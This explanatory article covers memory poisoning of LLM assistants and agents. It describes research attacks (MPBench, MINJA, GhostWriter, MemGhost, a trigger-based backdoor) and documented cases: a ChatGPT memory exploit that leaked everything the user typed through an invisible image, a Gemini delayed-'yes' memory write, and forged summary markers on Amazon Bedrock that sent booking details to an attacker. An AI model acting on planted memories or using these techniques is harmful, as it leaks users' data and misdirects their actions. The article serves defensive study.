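# Can outsiders alter what a learning AI system remembers or does? Memory tampering and closed memory designs

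## What a learning AI system stores and who can change it

AI assistants that run on large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly learn from use. They keep notes about the people they work for and reuse methods that worked before, and their developers may train later models on past conversations. Outsiders can alter what such a system stores, and thereby what it does. The easiest way is to send the assistant a false statement that it then stores on its own, which requires no break-in. Outsiders can also tamper with the text that developers train on, or gain direct access to the files that hold the memory or the model. "Closed memory" is a loose name for designs that block some of these attacks.

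Memory tampering is most serious for agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a browser to carry out tasks. A false memory leads a chatbot to give a wrong answer, which its user may notice, but it may lead an agent to send a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Weights, context and long-term memory

An assistant's weights, context and long-term memory hold the information that shapes its behaviour. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey comparing machine and human memory, calls these parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.

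A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. The context is the text the model is processing at a given moment, including the user's request, the conversation so far, and any email or document it has just opened. Long-term memory is stored outside the weights, in files or a database that the assistant reads from and writes to across sessions.

Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself. A larger context window does not remove the need for such files. It improves recall within a session, but its contents do not automatically carry over to the next one, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey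 on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*.

In most of these systems the weights stay fixed while people use them, so it may seem odd to speak of learning at all. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, give a formula that removes the puzzle. Simplified, it is:

output ∼ f_θ(current input ⊕ retrieved memory)

Here f_θ is the model with its weights θ, and ⊕ joins the two pieces of text, usually by pasting the retrieved entries into the prompt. The ∼ means that the model draws its output from a range of possible outputs, some more likely than others. The formula doesn't update θ, but the same question can get a different answer if the retrieved memory changes. An attacker can therefore change an assistant's behaviour by altering its memory, without reaching the weights.

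The distinction between a system's weights and its memory store is not always clear. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that keep memories in small add-on sets of parameters attached to a frozen model. Lin and colleagues describe another system, MemT-1.0, that records each new memory by changing a matrix of numbers while leaving the learned weights unchanged. An auditor can check a text note by reading it next to its source, but to correct one fact in a matrix, the auditor first needs evidence about which updates produced it.

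Stored content can also end up in the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. One false entry seems unlikely to leave a noticeable trace in a model trained on a very large number of conversations.

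### How one fact passes through a memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define an agent's memory system as *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*), where *S* is the persistent store. The write function *W* takes the context and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function *R* takes a query and returns some of the stored entries.

To illustrate the three, suppose a user tells an assistant that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers follow-ups by email. The example comes from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that gives Claude models a directory of memory files.

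1. The user's sentence enters the context. The model issues a request to create or edit a file in the memory directory, and the application around the model carries the request out. That is *W*.
2. The file now sits in *S*. The company that runs the application chooses where: a folder on a disk, a database, a cloud service.
3. A week later the user opens a new session and asks for help with Acme. An instruction that Anthropic's interface adds automatically tells the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else. The model lists the files and opens the right one, and the sentence about Acme is back in the context. That is *R*. The model then drafts an email where it might have suggested a call.

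The write function *W* takes the whole context as input, and the user's own words may be a small part of it. If the assistant has just opened a web page or a stranger's email, that text is also in the context, and *W* can use it when writing a memory entry. Dash and colleagues add that agents later retrieve such entries without checking their source.

Write functions have also become broader. When OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of its newer system, describes a background process that composes the memory from many past chats without an explicit request. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can now also use connected apps such as Gmail as sources.

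Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories. Dash and colleagues compare two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, so a false entry can reach the model without matching a search query.

Some entries are simple facts, some record what the agent did in an earlier task and how it turned out, and some are procedures, which are lists of steps that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as a higher-impact target than facts, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a fact only informs its reasoning.

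Writing and retrieval form a loop. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in personal agents that run for weeks at a time, where the stored state shapes the context and the agent's work in that context may rewrite the stored state. An error stored once can therefore affect the notes the agent writes next.

### The email about a colleague's address

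*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives a simple example of the danger. An office worker has an assistant that watches the inbox, manages the calendar and sends mail on request. Whenever a message arrives, the assistant processes it and writes something about it to long-term memory. An attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant stores the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, *R* returns the stored entry, and the message goes to the attacker.

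The false address in this story entered through the write path, the route by which new content passes into memory or weights during normal operation. The attacker had no password or direct access to the store, and could not influence what the user asked for later. Altering a system by supplying content that it learns or stores through its write path is called poisoning. Direct tampering bypasses the write path, as when someone opens the database and types in a different address.

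Both leave the same wrong line in *S*, but they call for different defences. Torres and colleagues assume that the store fully resists "out-of-band tampering" and that the user's account is secure, yet their attack gets its content stored in nearly every attempt. Even fully securing the database would therefore not have helped this office worker. Dash and colleagues also assume an attacker who cannot read or modify the memory, and they set aside privileged intruders as a separate and stronger threat. Filtering incoming mail, however well it works, would not stop a dishonest administrator from editing the store.

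The same distinction applies to weights. Planting text in a developer's training data is poisoning, while editing or replacing the weights file is direct tampering.

People often confuse memory poisoning with a related idea, prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document, email or web page as an instruction. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never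 be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. It recommends thinking of the model as a confusable deputy, a helper that a third party can trick into using its powers.

An attacker can use prompt injection to poison a memory, for instance with an email that tells the assistant to remember something. But an injected instruction must be in the context each time it is to have an effect, while a memory has to be poisoned only once. Poisoning also doesn't require instructions. One example from Dash and colleagues is a network guide which states, as if it were routine, that users keep their Wi-Fi connection by re-entering their credentials at a certain web address, which is in fact the attacker's. The sentence contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands has little to detect. The claim about the colleague's address can also be written as a statement of fact.

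### A correct record and a secret one

Security engineers separate integrity from confidentiality. For a memory store, integrity means roughly that the record is right, and confidentiality that it is secret. Encrypting the office assistant's address book would keep strangers from reading it but would not correct the false address.

A stored entry can be exactly what the assistant wrote and still be untrue, as the changed address is. Entries can also go wrong without an attacker. Lin and colleagues give the example of an authorised summariser that turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They also report an experiment, PASB, in which the notes stored from a session sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had. When the experimenters edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less in a new session.

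*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) rates the risk to confidentiality highest when several people share a store, because an agent may pick up one user's private details and reveal them to another. Lin and colleagues describe tests with synthetic users in which a retrieval function searched everyone's entries together and returned some that belonged to somebody else. Splitting the store by user prevented the leak, and so did checking who owned each entry before passing it to the model. Neither measure would have caught the false address, because it is in the right user's own store.

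One failure can also cause the other. In the office example, the attacker corrupts a record, which causes the assistant to hand over confidential mail.

### Who is in a position to interfere

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker can do. Vassilev's presentation of this approach lists control of the training data, the model, or the source code, and the mere ability to send queries. For an assistant with a memory, different people have these capabilities.

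- A stranger needs only the user's address. Zhang and colleagues chose email for their attacks partly for this reason: anyone who knows the address can deliver a message without prior authorisation. The stranger gets no feedback and has to hope that the assistant stores the right thing.
- Another user of the same assistant can talk to it. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, MINJA, that plants malicious records through ordinary queries alone. Torres and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a personal assistant, since the attacker would need the owner's credentials. The objection has much less force for an assistant that a whole company shares.
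- A data supplier controls text that ends up in a training set or in a document collection that the assistant searches. This could be a contractor who sells data or simply the owner of a public web page.
- A hosting company runs the machines. Under Anthropic's memory tool the model only requests file operations, and the customer's application performs them on storage that the customer controls. Whoever has administrative access to that storage can read, edit or delete the files without involving the model. If the same company also hosts the weights, they may be within its reach too.
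- An insider may be either of two quite different people. Torres and colleagues mean employees, contractors and vendors who send the same kind of deceptive email as a stranger, but who know the names and projects that make it convincing. An administrator with database credentials is also an insider, and can skip the email.

The assistant's owner may see very little of this. Zhang and colleagues assume that users do not routinely inspect the stored state, which may be a folder on a server or a database that is hard to read by eye. Some agents also process mail in the background on a timer and notify the user only if a preset condition is met.

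### Three meanings of "closed memory"

The term "closed memory" has no settled technical definition. Researchers study its parts under other names, and people who use the term may mean any of three things.

The first is protected storage, which is either tamper-resistant (hard to alter without authority) or, more weakly, tamper-evident (alterable, but any alteration can be detected). In *PerMIT* (2026), for example, entries never change once written, and the store changes only when the system adds or evicts entries. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers stores that agents across an organisation can read but not write, along with an audit log and a way to return to earlier versions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a cryptographic signature on every entry and claims that this would eliminate the poisoning of such databases. That claim is too strong for the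 office example, where the assistant itself writes the false address, and the entry will carry a valid signature unless something checks the content first.

The second meaning is restricted writing, where the design governs what may enter the store and what a stored entry may later cause. Lin and colleagues ask that every entry have an authenticated source and pass an explicit check before the system saves it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) frames the question as whether an attacker can "launder" the authority of an untrusted memory, so that the system treats a stranger's claim as the user's own instruction. Such a rule could block the false address, or let the assistant store it as an unconfirmed claim that cannot redirect mail.

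In the third sense, learning stops at release. The developer fixes the weights, but the long-term memory must also stop changing for the design to be closed, because new memories can change the behaviour of a model with frozen weights. Lin and colleagues describe one version, VerificAgent, in which people audit the candidate memories and then freeze the approved set. An office assistant built this way would ignore the attacker's email, but it would also keep writing to a colleague's old address after the colleague had really moved.

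## How outside content becomes a false memory

The email about the colleague's new address does no harm on the day it arrives. The assistant first has to write the claim into its store, where it lies unused, perhaps for weeks, until a user's request brings it back into the context. Even then, the model has to act on it. Dash and colleagues list three things that the attacker, who takes part only at the start, has to arrange in advance: that the agent writes something, that it writes what the attacker wants, and that a later session retrieves the entry and follows it.

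An attack can fail at each stage, so its overall chance of success is a product:

P(behaviour changes) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an attacker's content enters the store in 90% of attempts, later requests retrieve half of those entries, and the model acts on half of what it retrieves. The model's behaviour then changes in 22.5% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). Researchers report different parts of this product, sometimes under the same name, so a figure for "attack success" is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts it counts.

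### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and in who or what decides its content.

The simplest way to plant a false memory is with an explicit instruction. When a user asks an agent to remember something, the agent stores it. But models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an instruction on a web page to remember that the user prefers to skip a security check can work as if the user had typed it. An attacker can also make the instruction conditional, so that the agent saves the false entry only when the user answers "yes" to some ordinary question.

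Many agents are also instructed to save whatever seems relevant or important. This standing policy is in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model receives with every session. OpenClaw's prompt used vague wording of this kind. The agent checks incoming material against the policy as it works, so it can save something without being asked. An attacker can satisfy the policy with a false company rule or a false statement about the user. A subtler option is a made-up record of a successful earlier task, formatted like the agent's own notes. The agent may store the record as experience and later repeat the procedure, including a step that fetches a file from the attacker's server.

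The third channel is summarisation, which engineers call compaction. When the context window fills up or a session ends, the agent condenses what has happened into notes. The prompt for this step typically includes no instruction to keep the user's words separate from a stranger's, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. A claim repeated in different words across a long document is therefore more likely to end up in the notes. The attacker also has some control over when this happens, because a long document helps fill the window while the claim is still in it.

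Finally, some agents, including HERMES but not OpenClaw, turn experience into procedures. After a new kind of task, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user, HERMES may save the steps as a reusable skill. A step that came from an attacker's file is saved with the others, and nothing checks the skill between the agent's decision to save it and the save itself. HERMES also revises its skills as it uses them and treats steps that ran without error as validated, so later versions may come to depend on the malicious step. This risk follows from the design, but Dash and colleagues test each planted entry in only one follow-up session, which is too short to show whether the dependence develops.

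An attacker who uses an explicit instruction sets the wording of the memory entry. The attacker has less control when the entry comes from a standing policy, a summary or a procedure, because the model decides what to keep and how to word it. However, the planted text in these cases can look like any other business document, and filters built to catch prompt injection do noticeably worse on such text than on open commands.

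### What MPBench found on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure how well these channels work for an attacker. Each case runs over two sessions. In the first, the agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, and the material contains the attacker's text. The researchers then inspect the memory store, and a separate language model judges whether any entry contains the attacker's instruction. In the second session, the agent gets a new request on a related subject, and the judge model assesses whether the response follows the planted entry. Both agents ran GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings.

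The figures below are percentages. "Written" is a share of all cases, while "later influence" is a share of the successful writes only.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: written | HERMES: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repetition aimed at the summary | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
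| Plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Malicious step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 34 | 17 | 67 | 65 |

Later behaviour changed in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, based on multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results. These averages weight each kind of attack equally, although the skill attack has only 240 cases and the others have 600 each.

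Both agents ran the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues point to two design choices. First, HERMES saves content to memory more readily, because its retention policy is broad and its memory compaction starts at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text easily reaches. This matters most for the plausible false fact, which contains no command and is stored only if the agent finds it worth keeping. Second, a false entry is in HERMES's context in every session, whereas OpenClaw may never search for it.

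Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". The direction is plausible, but two agents are too few to establish a proportion. The researchers also compared whole agents instead of varying one design choice at a time, for example by raising only the compaction limit on HERMES, so we can't tell how much each choice contributes.

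The OpenClaw columns also show that counting bad entries in a memory store is a poor way to estimate the harm they will do. Commands that depended on the user's "yes" entered memory most often, but only one in seven of those that entered had an effect. Plain commands entered far less often, but almost half of those that did had an effect.

Real attackers might do better or worse than this. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the benchmark placed the attacker's text next to the user's request and labelled it as untrusted external data, whereas a real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such label. Another language model wrote the attack texts from templates, and nobody tuned them against the agents. Both points suggest that the rates could be higher in practice, though a different model could resist the attacks better than GPT-OSS-120B did.

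### MINJA and the nearly empty memory

MPBench's second request always concerns the subject of the planted entry. In a store that has been in use for months, a false entry also has to compete with legitimate entries on the same subject, and the history of MINJA shows that this competition can matter a lot.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong et al., 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only asks a shared agent questions, as any other user would. An earlier attack, AgentPoison, assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's memory directly.

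Suppose a hospital agent answers questions about patient records and saves its worked answers as examples for later questions. An attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks about A and adds text, called an indication prompt, that leads the agent to reason its way from A to B. The agent stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the store holds what looks like an ordinary question about A, answered by looking up B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may model its answer on that example.

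The reported success rates were over 95% for injection and over 70% on most datasets for the attack as a whole. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object that these figures come from idealised conditions, where the memory held little beforehand and the retrieval settings were fixed. They tested the attack on a health-record agent and varied both conditions.

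With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, somewhat below the original claim. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, four on general medical matters and two about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

This happens because the agent ranks stored questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and passes the closest three to the model. The doctor's question names only patient A. The attacker's stored questions also contain patient B's number and some explanation, so they are longer and rank below honest questions about A. When Sunil and colleagues let the agent retrieve more entries, the false ones reached the model again, and the attack's success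 rate rose to 20% with five entries and 38% with ten on GPT-4o-mini, and to 13% and 27% on Llama.

On Llama, the measured injection rate stayed at about 99%, but the attack failed every time. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model followed the pattern in the correct examples and ignored the false instruction. If so, good memories protect the agent by making the bad entry less likely to be retrieved and by making the model less likely to follow it once it is in the context.

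This small study used one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the indication prompt. A rate of 6.67% is not a whole number of successes out of 50, so the number of scored attempts must have been different. The "injection" rate is also ambiguous. On GPT-4o-mini, it fell to about 27% when legitimate memories were present and returned to 100% when the agent retrieved ten entries. Retrieving more entries should not affect whether the agent stored something earlier, so the rate seems to measure retrieval at least in part.

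Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack, but that does not quite follow. A false entry competes with the entries closest to the later question, and even a large store may hold very few of those for a new patient.

A larger test had a similar result for MINJA, but not for poisoning in general. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 2,000 harmless entries before attacking. MINJA succeeded on 45% of later test questions with a personal assistant that stored conversations word for word, and on 6% with a medical agent. When the personal assistant used Mem0 or LangMem, which extract and rewrite facts before saving them, MINJA succeeded on only 3%. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, and these systems drop parts of the chain or split it into separate entries. The attack also reduced accuracy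 on ordinary questions from 93% to 46% on the assistant with word-for-word storage, which an owner would presumably notice.

Wang and colleagues had a reason to show MINJA at its weakest, since they were presenting a rival attack. Theirs plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, in this case a short phrase in a later request. They word the false statement so that the trigger and the claim stay together when the memory system rewrites them. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of the triggered questions, and the agent still retrieved the planted entry more than 95% of the time when the store had grown to 7,000 harmless entries. A large memory therefore hampers an attacker whose entry resembles many others, but does little against one who designs the entry to be distinctive. The attacker must also get the trigger into the later request, either through another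 document or by guessing a phrase that the user will use.

Other attackers spread an attack over several memory entries. *MemIncept*, presented at the ICML conference, describes sets of queries that each look harmless but together bias the agent.

### Attacks that arrive by email

A stranger usually has no account on someone else's assistant, which rules out MINJA. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) and *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks closer to what a stranger could do. MemoryGraft plants false experiences for the agent to imitate, and Zombie Agents uses malicious web pages that an agent finds while searching. Torres and colleagues criticise both papers for testing agents that their own researchers had built. They add that the web attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates from memory would prevent.

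GhostWriter, an attack designed by Torres and colleagues, uses ordinary emails and calendar invitations. The researchers first ran each agent through a simulated working week and saved the resulting memory, so that the false entries would be stored among genuine ones. They then tried 16 attack scenarios, five times each, on five memory architectures. A-Mem, Mem0, Letta and MemoryOS keep facts, summaries or records of exchanges, while ExpeL keeps examples of tasks and how the agent carried them out. They ran each architecture with four models: the small Llama 3.1 8B and one each from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families.

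The malicious content entered memory in about 98% of attempts, because most of these architectures keep something from every message they process. Only Mem0 and ExpeL fell below 100%, because they transform the text before saving it and sometimes lost the attacker's part.

The figure already assumes a store that no outsider could tamper with, so better protection of the database would not lower it. The agent itself makes all of these writes, with full permission.

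The later stages were less reliable. With the GPT and DeepSeek models, a user's harmless request retrieved the false entry about 94% of the time. On Mem0 and ExpeL, the rate fell as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama. The entry changed the agent's behaviour, which Torres and colleagues call activation, in about 60% of cases on average. They give this rate as "after retrieval", so it is apparently a share of retrieved entries, not of all attempts. The share of all attempts would then be lower, especially where only 57% of entries were retrieved.

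Malicious text can enter an agent's memory and still rarely affect later sessions. In a side experiment, Torres and colleagues sent the agents a standard prompt injection text from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that take effect immediately. It entered memory about as often as GhostWriter's emails did, but it influenced later sessions in at most 16.7% of cases because the agents seldom retrieved it. These systems retrieve memories using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and pick the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the request. Unlike GhostWriter's emails, the AgentDojo text did not resemble requests that the user would probably make, such as sending a message to a client.

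The architecture mattered most for ExpeL. Its activation rate ranged from 28% to 63% depending on the model, the lowest of the five, because ExpeL presents memories as earlier examples rather than established facts, and an agent has less reason to obey an example. But when the AgentDojo text took effect immediately, it succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time, while it almost always failed against most of the others. Choosing ExpeL for its resistance to false memories would therefore leave an agent vulnerable to outside instructions that take effect immediately.

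A low activation rate can also mean that the agent is not very capable. MemoryOS with Llama had a rate of 42%, and Torres and colleagues observed that this pair struggled even to carry out the user's request.

The effect of an email's wording also depended on the attacker's aim. Some emails gave orders, some stated false facts, and others made polite requests. Polite requests worked poorly when the attacker wanted the agent to exceed its authority, for example by sending mail without the user's review. Agents tended to treat these requests as optional guidelines. When the aim was to pass information to an outsider, polite requests worked about as well as they did for most other aims.

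### One email, and a user who notices nothing

An agent that stores a false address may also tell the user, "I've noted your colleague's new email," which gives the user a chance to object. GhostWriter's figures do not account for this, but Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent does not mention what it stored. Their attack, MemGhost, is a single email written by a language model trained for the purpose.

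Zhang and colleagues test the attack on WhisperBench, which sends the email through a real mail server into an inbox with harmless messages on various subjects. An attempt succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, its visible response doesn't reveal that it did so, and the memory changes its answer to a related request in a later session. The benchmark's 108 cases cover false facts and false preferences, with consequences in areas such as health, money and cybersecurity. They used 52 cases to train the email-writing model and kept 56 for the test.

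When the agents checked email in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of the held-out cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked for the mail and read the reply, the rates were 75.0% on OpenClaw and 48.2% on the Claude agent. Five cruder attacks, which all asked the agent outright to save something and not mention it, never succeeded on either agent. The 87.5% rate represents 49 successes in 56 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94%.

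Zhang and colleagues chose their cases in a way that raises these numbers. They started with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the harmful behaviour. The test therefore measures how often an email can plant a memory that already works on that agent. Most of the 92 rejected memories would presumably have done little even if the email had planted them perfectly.

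Even among the selected cases, the agents followed false memories about cybersecurity less often than those about other subjects, though they saved them just as readily. These results are averages over six models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' safety training, which sometimes stops them from giving dangerous security advice whatever their notes contain.

On OpenClaw with the model MiniMax-M2.5, the attack planted a false memory in 98.2% of the cases where a user was reading along, but it went unnoticed in only 21.4%. That model tends to include its working in the reply, which exposed the attack. Users like models that keep their tool use out of sight, but this also hides the write to memory.

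Zhang and colleagues then had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's end-to-end success rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% on the Claude Code SDK agent. Most of the drop on OpenClaw came because the attack was no longer hidden from the user. The email still planted the false memory there in 67.9% of cases, and the memory still changed later behaviour in 48.2%. Asking for a report helps a user who reads it, recognises the entry as false and removes it, but it doesn't protect against mail the agent handles overnight with nobody watching.

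### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

These studies measure different things, so comparing their results does not show that MemGhost is the most dangerous attack or that HERMES is the weakest agent.

| Study | Who plants the content | Reported result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Author of a file, message or web page | 34% and 67% written; 17% and 65% later influence | All cases for writing; successful writes for influence |
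| Torres and colleagues | Sender of an email or invitation | 98% written; 60% activated | All attempts for writing; apparently retrieved entries for activation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sender of one email | 87.5% and 71.4% written, unnoticed and acted on | 56 cases with memories already known to work |
| Sunil and colleagues | Another user of a shared agent | 62% and 53%, falling to 6.67% and 0% | Attempts on one question about one patient |
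| Wang and colleagues, retesting MINJA | Another user of a shared agent | 45% with word-for-word storage, 3% on Mem0 | Later test questions to a personal assistant |

GhostWriter's 60% and the 65% for HERMES are close but appear to be measured differently. The HERMES figure is a share of all the entries the agent wrote, so entries that were never retrieved count as failures. GhostWriter's figure appears to leave those entries out. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as failed if the user could have noticed it, although it would be a success by the criteria of the other studies in the table.

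OpenClaw and HERMES both appear in two of the benchmarks, so the results can be compared directly. On MPBench, the attacks changed later behaviour in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. On WhisperBench, with background mail, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 82.1% on HERMES. The WhisperBench rates are far higher, and the gap between the agents is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 38 on MPBench.

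The two tests differed in several ways. WhisperBench used GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-OSS-120B, a trained attacker in place of templates, and false memories that Zhang and colleagues had selected on OpenClaw. The two papers also describe OpenClaw's memory differently. Dash and colleagues write that it retrieves memories only when the model calls the search tool. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents of this type load certain core files into the context at every run, and only the more casual notes depend on a search. Both descriptions may be right about different files. If so, retrieving memories only through search protects OpenClaw only as long as the false entry stays out of the core files, and a well-written email may well get it into them.

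## Memory tampering in products people use

Researchers have planted false memories in ChatGPT, in Gemini and in a travel assistant built on Amazon's cloud. The best-documented attempts outside research come from ordinary businesses that wanted AI assistants to recommend them. None of the reports on these cases identifies anyone who lost money or data because of a false memory.

### ChatGPT and the invisible image

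Within three months of the rollout of ChatGPT's memory feature, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a website could write to it, and he reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to read a page, and instructions on that page led the model to call the tool it uses to save memories. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a press report that ChatGPT recorded its user as being 102 years old, living in the Matrix and insisting that the Earth was flat. OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

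A month later Rehberger reported a more serious version, described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. This time he planted an instruction that told ChatGPT to display an image from his server and put the user's words into the image's web address, so the server received those words whenever the app loaded the image. Because ChatGPT's memory carried the instruction into every new chat, the attacker received everything the user typed from then on, along with ChatGPT's replies. The user could have found the planted entry in the saved memories, but the image was invisible and nothing in the conversation gave a reason to look.

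OpenAI already defended against the image trick by checking whether a web address was safe to display. But each app had to run the check itself, and OpenAI had added it only to the web version. The iOS app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps later shipped with the same flaw. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. The fix stopped the data from leaving, but according to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still store arbitrary memories.

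OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, so it's unclear how much of this still applies. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figures for the new version, including a rise in factual recall from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. That figure measures how well ChatGPT remembers, not how often it would accept a planted claim. A system with better recall may also recall false entries more reliably.

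### Gemini and the delayed "yes"

Gemini was harder to attack because it generally did not use sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted text. Rehberger got around this in late 2024 by planting an instruction that made Gemini save the memory later, after it had processed the text. He explains the method in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red in early 2025.

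He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. A line at the top of the document instructed Gemini to end the summary with a request to save certain facts about the user if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary then included an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. When the user answered "yes", Gemini treated the save as the user's own request. It stored a nickname, an age of 102, a liking for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the Earth is flat. MPBench's commands that take effect only after the user says "yes" work the same way.

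An attentive user could have caught this either from the conditional request in the on-screen summary or from the notice, with a link to the saved information, that Gemini showed whenever it wrote a memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The likelihood rating seems fair for this version, which needs a user who uploads a stranger's document, keeps chatting and overlooks the notice. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. He promised to amend his post if Google changed anything. The post has no such amendment, but that does not establish that the attack still works.

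Techzine reports that Google had earlier dealt with data theft from Gemini by restricting how it displayed links. Once there was no known way to get data out, the company took no further steps against prompt injection or the delayed trick. OpenAI similarly fixed the flaw that allowed data theft but not the one that allowed false memories. These priorities are easier to defend for a chatbot that only answers questions than for an agent that sends mail to addresses stored in its memory.

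Besides uploaded documents, attackers can use emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) presents a study with 14 scenarios of such attacks against Gemini-powered assistants. Permanent memory poisoning is one of the study's five classes of threat.

### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Companies use Amazon Bedrock Agents to build their own assistants. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used it to build a chatbot that could book trips and read websites. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes how a web page poisoned the chatbot's memory through the summary that Bedrock writes at the end of each session.

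Bedrock gives the summarising model a prompt in which markers show where the conversation begins and ends. Any web page that the chatbot has read is part of that conversation. The attack had these steps:

1. The attacker persuades the user to give the chatbot a link to a page about national parks. The page contains text that human readers cannot see.
2. The hidden text includes a forged end marker, followed by the attacker's instructions. The summarising model takes these for part of its own orders, because they appear to stand outside the conversation.
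3. A forged start marker follows, with an invented exchange that repeats the instructions and makes the model more likely to include them.
4. The model writes the instructions into the summary under a made-up heading, "validation goal", and Bedrock saves the summary as memory.
5. Days later the user books a trip. Bedrock has placed the memory among the agent's system instructions, so the agent makes the booking and also sends its details to the attacker's server.

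The user saw nothing wrong in either session. In the first, the chatbot answered the question about parks, since the hidden text targeted the later summary. In the second, it confirmed the booking as usual. Developers can configure Bedrock to keep such memories for up to 365 days.

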